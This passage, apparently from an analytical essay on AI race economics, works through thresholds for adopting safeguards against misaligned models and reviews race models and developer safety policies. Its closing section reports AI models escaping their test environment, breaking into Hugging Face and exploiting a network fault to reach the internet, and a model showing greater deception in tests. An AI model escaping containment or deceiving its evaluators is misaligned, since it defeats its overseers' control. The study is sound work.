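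A reversal is less likely for larger catastrophes. If the damage would be $100 trillion and the developer could still lose only $500 billion, users would have to lose more than $39.8 billion from the delay before society's threshold rose above 0.8 percent, even if the developer kept none of the benefit. For a developer without rivals, the case for outside pressure is therefore strongest when the damage from a catastrophe could far exceed the company's assets and the safeguard costs users little.

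### Customers who pay for safety

A developer can recover some of the cost of safeguards if customers will pay more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about canceling a booking. These mistakes hurt the agencies' reputations but not the provider's. Because a safer model is worth more to the agencies, the provider can charge them more for it, which gives it a reason to invest in safety even if it is not liable for accidents.

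In the model, the provider first chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Because the provider has to bargain, it receives only part of the value that its safety training creates. If it charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as its customers, it receives half, so it stops investing when another dollar of training would bring the firms less than two dollars of benefit. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more, but each negotiates separately. Competition, however, generally pushes the firms' own safety training above the amount that would maximize the industry's total profit.

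Suppose the safeguard in the running example also prevents everyday mistakes that would cost business customers $0.2 billion, and the developer collects half of that amount through higher fees. The developer's net cost falls to $0.1 billion and its threshold to 0.4 percent. Society's net cost falls to $2 billion, which also gives a threshold of 0.4 percent, so the two thresholds are now equal. If the developer could collect the full $0.2 billion, the fees would cover its cost, and the safeguard would be worth adopting at any credence.

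However, Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. A travel agency can see when its chatbot gives bad advice, and it gains directly from preventing this. But it has little reason to pay to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, because it would bear only a tiny part of the damage and would benefit just as much if someone else paid.

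Customer demand therefore supports a safeguard against catastrophe mainly when it also makes the product better in everyday use. Some safeguards make the product worse. For example, customers may pay less for a model that gives up more readily, a trade-off OpenAI described with Astra. If this reduced the developer's profits by $0.1 billion, the safeguard would cost the developer $0.3 billion in total and raise its threshold to 1.2 percent.

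## How competition raises the developer's threshold

A developer with rivals also faces a race cost, which is $10 billion in the running example (a 2 percent chance of losing a $500 billion lead). This raises the safeguard's cost to the developer from $0.2 billion to $10.2 billion. The safeguard is worth $25 billion to the developer if the model is misaligned, so the developer's threshold is 41 percent ($10.2 billion divided by $25 billion), up from 0.8 percent without rivals. Society's threshold stays at 0.44 percent because rivals gain what the developer loses.

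Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of misalignment is 10 percent. The safeguard then prevents an expected loss to society of $50 billion at a cost of $2.2 billion. But it would cost the developer $10.2 billion and prevent an expected loss to the developer of only $2.5 billion, so the developer releases the model without the safeguard.

If the chance of losing the lead were 6 percent, the race cost would be $30 billion and the developer's threshold would be 121 percent. The developer would then not adopt the safeguard, however strong the evidence of misalignment. The threshold passes 100 percent when the race cost exceeds $24.8 billion, which corresponds to a chance of losing the lead of just under 5 percent.

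The race cost has such a large effect because the developer pays it whether or not the model is misaligned. The safeguard creates a 2 percent chance of losing $500 billion. It also has a 5 percent chance of saving the developer the same amount, but only if the model is misaligned. The ratio of these probabilities accounts for 40 percentage points of the developer's threshold, and the cost of running the safeguard adds the remaining 0.8 points.

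Governments may make similar choices. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival country unacceptable. They would tolerate an even higher probability of misalignment.

### A more dangerous rival

If the rival that gains the lead is less careful than the developer, the safeguard also creates a replacement risk, the added danger of having that rival in front. Unlike the race cost, this is a loss to everyone.

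Suppose a catastrophe would be 1 percentage point more likely if the rival led than if the developer led and used its safeguard. One percent of $10 trillion is $100 billion, and the rival has a 2 percent chance of taking the lead, so the replacement risk costs society $2 billion. This raises the total cost of the safeguard from $2.2 billion to $4.2 billion, and society's threshold for a safeguard that one developer adopts alone from 0.44 to 0.84 percent.

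The developer's threshold hardly changes, because the replacement risk would cost the developer only $0.1 billion even if it would lose its full $500 billion in a catastrophe that its rival caused. The table omits this amount from the developer's threshold.

| Chance of losing the lead | Race cost | Developer's threshold | Society's threshold, including replacement risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $0 | 0.8 percent | 0.44 percent |
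| 0.5 percent | $2.5 billion | 11 percent | 0.54 percent |
| 1 percent | $5 billion | 21 percent | 0.64 percent |
| 2 percent | $10 billion | **41 percent** | **0.84 percent** |
| 4 percent | $20 billion | 81 percent | 1.24 percent |
| 6 percent | $30 billion | 121 percent | 1.64 percent |

Replacement risk can make a useful safeguard harmful. At a credence of 1 percent, for example, the safeguard would do more harm than good if the rival were over 1.4 percentage points more likely than the developer to cause a catastrophe. Developers use this kind of argument to justify staying ahead. Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have defended their companies' part in the race by suggesting that others would handle the technology less safely.

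However, an extra percentage point is a lot in this example, because at a credence of 0.84 percent the developer's own model has only a 0.084 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without the safeguard. The rival's would have to be about 12 times as dangerous. A rival that was worse than the developer only in lacking the safeguard would raise society's threshold to just 0.45 percent. To justify refusing a safeguard at a credence of several percent, the developer would need to show that its rival was far more reckless or that the safeguard was much more likely to make it lose the lead.

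### Giving up safety to win

The running example takes the race cost as given and considers one safeguard. In reality, each developer's precautions depend on what the others do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which every team takes this into account when choosing its level of safety.

Each team has a capability, which measures how quickly it could build advanced AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

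A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives an example where enmity is 0.4, so a team regards losing to a rival as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

If a rival is about to succeed with perfect safety, losing is worth 0.6 to a team with an enmity of 0.4. The team would therefore rather win, as long as its own chance of causing a disaster is below 40 percent. In the running example, even a model that is certainly misaligned has only a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the team would release that model if it had no other way to win.

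The developer in the running example has an enmity of 1, because its lead is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would also cost it $500 billion. Its threshold is 41 percent, rather than far above 100 percent, only because the safeguard would probably not make it lose the lead. If the lead were worth $250 billion, its enmity would be 0.5 and its threshold 21 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest when every team's capability is public. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the first and second teams, and let *s* be the first team's safety.

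1. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. Winning at that level of safety is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team.
3. Losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, because the first team succeeds with probability *s*.
4. The second team is indifferent when these are equal, which happens when *s* = Δ/*e*.

With an enmity of 1 and a capability gap of 0.2, the first team chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake if the first were any more careful. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent. Halving the enmity reduces it to 60 percent. The first team can choose complete safety without giving the second a reason to overtake only if its capability lead is at least as large as the enmity.

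To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A higher *μ* means that skill matters more to the result and skimping on safety matters less. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
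| 2 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, because each team has a smaller chance of winning. A team that cuts safety bears the extra danger only if it wins, so a smaller chance of winning makes it more willing to take the risk. When no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if that value is above 1.

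Information raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners could decide the race. If they know nothing, they all choose the same level of safety, based on an average over close races and easy wins. If they know that a race is close, the leader has to take large risks to stay ahead.

Both patterns have exceptions. With two teams, a *μ* of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when all capabilities are public. Adding teams can also make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only low-capability teams take risks in that case, and a larger field is less likely to have a low-capability winner.

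In the model, what a team gives up by being cautious depends on the race. It gives up the most when rivals are close together and each regards losing the race as nearly as bad as a disaster. The results can't be used to find the credence at which a team would adopt a particular safeguard, because the model has no separate probability of misalignment and assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger it creates.

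### When a shared catastrophe stops mattering

Tan shows that even the prospect of a catastrophe that would ruin every developer sometimes gives a developer no reason to hold back when it is choosing between leading and following.

The model has two competitors, which could be companies or countries, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Let π be the probability that the AGI is aligned when the first competitor deploys it, *V* the value of winning, *I* the cost of deployment and *R* the loss that each competitor suffers in a catastrophe. In the simplest version, the winner takes everything and a misaligned AGI always causes a catastrophe. The expected payoffs are:

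- leading: π*V* − (1 − π)*R* − *I*
- following: −(1 − π)*R*

The follower gets no prize but suffers the same catastrophe with the same probability. Subtracting its payoff from the leader's leaves π*V* − *I*, which does not contain *R*. Each competitor therefore wants to lead whenever the expected prize is greater than the cost of deployment, however bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, suppose the prize and each competitor's loss in a catastrophe are both $500 billion, the chance of alignment is 40 percent and deployment costs almost nothing. Leading has an expected payoff of $200 billion minus $300 billion, a loss of $100 billion. Following has an expected loss of $300 billion, so a competitor will choose to lead even though it expects to lose money. If each would lose $5 trillion in a catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2.8 trillion from leading and $3 trillion from following,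 so leading would still be better by $200 billion.

In cases like this, which Tan calls the "suicide region," competitors deploy at an expected loss because following would be worse. A developer without rivals would wait until π*V* exceeded *I* + (1 − π)*R*. In the example, this requires a prize of more than $750 billion, or $7.5 trillion if the catastrophe would cost each competitor $5 trillion. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't stop the race, but only increases the number of cases in which every competitor races at an expected loss.

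In this model, a competitor would hold back once π falls below *I*/*V*, which means the chance of misalignment is above 1 − *I*/*V*. If deployment costs 2 percent of the prize, that threshold is 98 percent. Evidence of misalignment can still change the decision by making the prize less likely, but it has to be almost conclusive. Evidence that a catastrophe would be larger than expected makes no difference. Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would be unlikely to slow the race on its own.

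This result depends on the assumption that waiting doesn't change the danger. Tan assumes that the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research, but if one competitor holds back, the other deploys at the same time and with the same safety, so holding back adds no research. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that doesn't strike first can expect to avoid the war, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

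To see how much the assumption matters, suppose that waiting would reduce the probability of catastrophe by *x*. The advantage of leading is then

π*V* − *I* − *x* × *R*

and the size of the catastrophe matters again. With a $500 billion prize, a 40 percent chance of alignment and a loss of $500 billion, a competitor would wait if doing so cut the risk by more than 40 percentage points. With a loss of $5 trillion, a cut of more than 4 points would be enough.

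If the rival is less careful, *x* is negative and the formula describes replacement risk. Waiting makes a catastrophe more likely, and a larger *R* strengthens the case for leading. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Perversely, the competitor that most fears catastrophe and least trusts its rivals has the strongest reason to race. Both competitors may believe they are the more careful one, although at most one can be right.

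In the running example, the safeguard changes the danger because the developer will probably keep its lead and its model will be less likely to cause a catastrophe. Tan's result corresponds to the extreme case in which the safeguard is certain to give the lead to a rival that is just as dangerous as the developer would have been without the safeguard. Then *d* is zero, and no credence would justify adopting the safeguard. This case describes two developers about to deploy equally risky systems on the same day reasonably well, but it fits poorly when the nearest rival is months behind, because the leader could use that time to make its system safer.

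Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The competitors in that model choose whether to race, whereas Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will go ahead.

### When a rival might also wait

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how both results can arise in the same race. In its model, two sides decide whether to build superintelligence, and if both build it, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds it, there is no risk of doom. Otherwise, the risk depends only on whether the winner's AI is aligned.

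Tan's result is that if one side expects the other to build, it faces the same chance of doom whatever it does, so it may as well try to win. But if it expects the other to pause, it can avoid the danger by pausing too, so building is worthwhile only if the probability of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is how bad doom would be. Above this cutoff, neither side would break a mutual pause that it trusted the other to keep.

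The cutoff is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The cutoff does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, since nobody loses if both pause. But a developer that counts only its own money may have a much higher cutoff. If winning would earn it $500 billion and doom would cost it the same amount, its cutoff would be 50 percent.

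These cutoffs are probabilities of doom, so the corresponding credences in misalignment are higher. If a misaligned AI had a 10 percent chance of causing doom, as in the running example, a 1 percent cutoff would correspond to a 10 percent credence in misalignment. With a 10 percent cutoff, a developer would have to be certain of misalignment before it preferred a mutual pause to building alone.

A single decision to build or pause leaves out most of what happens in a real race, where developers can speed up, slow down and react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that continually choose how fast to develop their AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only when the more capable system is beyond what safety research can handle, and the risk rises or stays the same as the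 system gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

The leading firm therefore has some control over the danger. If it pauses, safety research catches up and the risk falls, which protects its future profits and its rival's. The trailing firm has no such control, because its capability doesn't affect the risk until it catches up with the leader.

The firms may both race at top speed, or they may both advance at the pace of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Which of these can last depends on the disaster rate that racing would bring, averaged in a way that gives more weight to the near future. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by *α* a year and lowers its rival's by *β* a year, and that safety research advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. There are two cutoffs:

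- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent pacing isn't stable, because either firm would gain by racing.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and perpetual racing is not.
- Between the two, both are stable, and both firms would be better off pacing.

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits when both firms race instead of pacing. If the risk is smaller than this, racing is more profitable even after accounting for the risk of disaster. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up all the growth from its own work and is still hurt by its rival's work. If the risk exceeds this upper cutoff, a leader would slow down for a time even if its rival never did.

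For example, if *α* is 20 percent, *β* is 10 percent and *g* is one half, the cutoffs are disaster rates of 5 and 10 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the disaster rate, so their model does not include a credence in misalignment. But if a misaligned system caused disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year and an aligned one never did, these cutoffs would correspond to credences of about 50 and 100 percent. This conversion ignores what firms would learn from each year without a disaster.

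If safety research advanced at nine-tenths of full speed, the credences would fall to about 10 and 20 percent, because racing would bring less extra growth. If profits responded ten times as strongly to development, the lower cutoff would be 50 percent a year. A misaligned system would have a disaster rate of only 10 percent, so firms would race even if they were certain of misalignment. If the danger grows as the race continues, more patient firms are also easier to keep pacing, because they give more weight to later years.

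Between the cutoffs, whether a developer slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do, so two developers with the same profits and evidence could make opposite choices. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader has a small advantage and has just reached the limit of what safety research can handle. If its rival would also slow down, slowing down leads to permanent safety. If the rival would always race, slowing down gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once, so the leader races even though the difference is only about 1.5 percent.

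The firms can sustain pacing with the threat that if either one stops, both will race forever. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. In a version of the model with hidden progress, firms see a rival's new capabilities only after a delay, so a firm that secretly speeds up can use the delay to build a lead that its rival will never close. If the risk is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing, whatever the delay. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. If the risk always stays above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it however long the delay is.

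With the same growth rates and a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing would remain worthwhile for the developer with a delay of up to about two years if the disaster rate were 6 percent a year, or about eight years if it were 8 percent. In an industry where profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, these limits would be about 11 weeks and 10 months. Developers already use models internally before releasing them, so delays of a few weeks are realistic.

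Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps. The results differ because teams in the earlier model choose their safety once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information only to decide when to take risks. When the race continues, developers can also use information to respond to a rival that speeds up, which makes speeding up less attractive.

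If two tied firms have already gone far beyond what safety research can handle, they prefer to keep racing, because they would have to pause for a long time and would still be exposed to danger during the pause. The credence needed to persuade a developer to slow down is therefore likely to rise as the developer moves further ahead of safety research.

Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the firms' loss from a disaster. They note that firms would be easier to keep pacing if they also counted some of society's losses. Similarly, in the running example, the developer's threshold falls when it counts a larger share of society's losses.

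### Crowded races and public commitments

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

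Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that dropped out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Tan's reasoning is similar, but Dziuda's applies only when the market is large enough. Below the critical size, firms expect to gain from AGI even after allowing for the danger.

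More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses when the market reaches the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that in a market with few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because firms put some of them into safety. Limiting access to computing power in such a market could therefore raise the risk.

If a firm convincingly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals have less reason to hurry and should slow down too. All the firms can end up better off. The commitment has to be hard to break, since rivals would have no reason to respond to a plan the firm could quietly drop.

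A response of this kind would reduce the race cost. In the running example, if a binding public commitment led rivals to slow down enough to cut the developer's chance of losing its lead from 2 to 1 percent, the race cost would fall to $5 billion and the developer's threshold to 21 percent. A safeguard adopted in secret would not have this effect. The published results don't translate directly into a credence in misalignment, but they suggest that the developer's threshold depends on whether its rivals can see and believe what it is doing.

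### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition doesn't always make developers release too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release a product now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. Releasing early gives a firm a larger market share. It also reveals whether the product is safe, and if the two products are similar, the rival learns something about the safety of its own.

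The model gives thresholds for the probability that a product is unsafe, meaning that it will certainly cause a catastrophe if released. Suppose that private tests are perfect, the two products are always either both safe or both unsafe, and both periods matter equally. Suppose also that a catastrophe costs a firm four times one period's profit, and that a firm releasing first keeps 75 percent of the market. Firms cooperating to maximize their joint profit would both wait if the probability were above 20 percent. Competing firms will both release immediately at any probability up to 24 percent. Between 24 and 27 percent, they will do so only if each expects the other to.

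This increase is far smaller than the jump from 0.8 to 41 percent in the running example, mainly because being first is worth much less here relative to the firm's own loss in a catastrophe. It is also smaller because the firm that waits keeps a quarter of the market.

If private tests are less reliable, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release. One or both can then delay even when releasing immediately would earn them more in total. As the probability of an unsafe product rises, competition first leads firms to release too early, then too late, and finally makes no difference because neither would release early in any case. In the middle range, competition lowers the credence at which a developer will delay.

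That depends on a firm being able to survive its rival's failure. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, and that a firm which has not released anything loses nothing from its rival's catastrophe. Waiting therefore protects a firm from the danger as well as giving it information. If the catastrophe would ruin both firms, waiting does not provide that protection.

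## How people and companies behave when safety costs them a lead

The race models describe what developers would do if they weighed costs and risks as the formulas assume. An experiment with paid volunteers tests part of this reasoning. The evidence on companies comes from their written safety policies and the few occasions when one has slowed down on its own.

### A race between volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from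 the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine.

Participants earned points worth 2 pence each. In each round, they received 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that participant received 2.4 points and the other received 0.6. Most of the money came from a prize of 100 points, or £2, for whoever had gone furthest by the end. Participants who tied split the prize.

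Unsafe choices created a risk of a setback that wiped out everything the participant had earned in the race, but only if that participant won or tied. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the participant chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For participants who make the same choice in every round, the payoff formulas give these expected earnings in points:

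| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

If a rival always chooses Safe, always choosing Unsafe is worthwhile only when the maximum risk is below about 51 percent. That threshold rises to about 92 percent if the rival always chooses Unsafe. The break-even risk therefore depends heavily on what the rival does, as does the developer's threshold in the running example.

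After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time on average. The rate was 64 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and 56 percent in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups and found no significant difference. They added the 10 percent group later, and its higher rate was only just statistically significant. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. In the 90 percent group, two participants who always chose Safe could expect to earn almost nine times as much as two who always chose Unsafe, but people still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

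The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant chose Unsafe. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the participant's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. In another analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so some of the apparent reaction may come from pairs in which both people took risks throughout.

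The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe next, but this was significant in only one of the two most detailed models. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated association reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Position is also hard to separate from habit, because people who often choose Unsafe move faster and tend to be in front. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn that the associations don't establish cause and effect.

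### From a £2 prize to a company

The experiment offered a £2 prize, so it can't show how a board would weigh a lead worth $500 billion. Participants spent about 20 minutes on the whole study, faced one anonymous rival, and had no shareholders, regulators or reputation to consider. Participants in every group had a rival, so the experiment also can't show how much competition increases the risks people take.

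The setback also differs from an AI catastrophe because it affected only the winner's own earnings. In the 90 percent group, the best strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han identify is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, this leaves the participant half a step behind, where the setback can't affect them. Losing a real race would not protect a developer from a catastrophe caused by the winner's model. The experiment therefore covers the race cost but has no equivalent of a counted share.

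The experiment has one advantage over evidence from real companies. Participants had to pass a test on the rules and saw their personal risk on screen in every round, so it is very unlikely that they chose Unsafe because they disputed the danger. When a developer refuses a safeguard, that is always a possible explanation. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people who agree about a risk will take more of it after a rival does, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a company.

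### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. A later version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

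In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It now lists some safeguards it will maintain whatever its rivals do, including its existing protections against using models to make chemical and biological weapons. It presents more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them alone.

The stated reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument combines replacement risk with the loss of the careful developer's future safety work, which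 the running example leaves out.

Anthropic (2026) gives other reasons in its announcement of the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

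Anthropic also reports that it could introduce its existing protections alone at reasonable cost, but that some later ones might be impossible without help. One example is a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. The research organization RAND considers that standard currently unattainable. A developer may therefore be unable to adopt a safeguard, no matter how low the safeguard's break-even threshold is.

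An appendix to version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
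| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

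A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

These commitments fit the pattern in the running example. A developer with no rival close behind has almost no race cost, and its threshold is near 0.8 percent. If all its rivals are equally careful, it also loses little by matching them. The appendix contains no commitment to delay in a close race against at least one careless competitor, where the developer's threshold reaches 41 percent. In April 2026, Anthropic added a clarification that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

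The appendix is good evidence that Anthropic's decisions depend on its rivals, but it doesn't show why. A company could write the same three commitments whether it feared losing customers or feared reckless rivals, because a long lead or careful competitors would remove both worries. The difference matters for policy because replacement risk, unlike the race cost, is a harm to society.

### Criticism of the change

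Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, at first reacted negatively to the new policy. They argue that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps regulation if it had broken the old promise, and a pause would have convincingly signaled that the company thought the danger was serious.

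A public promise of this kind can lower a developer's threshold. Suppose the developer in the running example had promised to adopt the safeguard and would lose $5 billion in trust and business if it broke the promise. Keeping the promise would then cost a net $5.2 billion instead of $10.2 billion, and the threshold would fall from 41 to 21 percent. The effect would be smaller if the promise had an exception the developer could invoke without much embarrassment. Williams and Freund were less worried than some other critics partly for this reason, and partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

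Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published its first one, and Williams and Freund worry that some might treat the rewrite as permission to weaken theirs. They also worry that many people who had understood the pause commitment as binding, and whom Anthropic had not corrected, may trust its new promises less. They think the company could have made more commitments that don't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. If collective action is the real problem, they think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

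Anthropic defends the change partly by arguing that the old policy discouraged honesty. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would force it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. The new policy instead requires regular public Risk Reports, in which Anthropic can admit that a danger is high even if it decides to proceed. Williams and Freund came to view the change more favorably for this reason, and they note that Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguard. But Anthropic still judges most of its own progress, and if it called the risk unacceptable in a report while defending a release, that would probably provoke less reaction than a pause.

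The defense is reasonable if the company would have ignored or evaded its promise anyway, but weaker if the promise would sometimes have changed its decision. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is true, because there is no publicly known case in which the company had to choose between pausing and invoking the exception.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. OpenAI's approach to competitors has a different starting point from Anthropic's. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes strong safeguards the default for dangerous capabilities but lets the company relax them if another developer releases a similarly capable system without "comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards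 would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

By contrast, Anthropic's new policy makes less demanding commitments by default and stronger ones if its rivals are careful or far behind. The default matters because companies know little about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. Under OpenAI's framework, the same uncertainty would leave the stronger safeguards in place.

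OpenAI's conditions also don't take lost customers into account. They concern *d*, the amount of danger that a safeguard removes. If a rival already sells a model that helps people make weapons, OpenAI prevents less harm by restricting its own, because a would-be attacker can use the rival's. The same reasoning doesn't work well for misalignment. A rival's misaligned model adds its own danger without making OpenAI's model any safer, so safeguards against misalignment could be just as useful as before.

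Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception soon after OpenAI introduced it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, so the exception may change.

### Delays that a developer accepted alone

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 suggests that competition does not always prevent a developer from slowing down on its own. In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

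Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing costs of the monitored work. On $20 billion of computing, that would be $4 billion. A safeguard that cost this much to run would give the developer in the running example a threshold of 16 percent even without rivals.

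More delays followed in September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them exploited a network fault to gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

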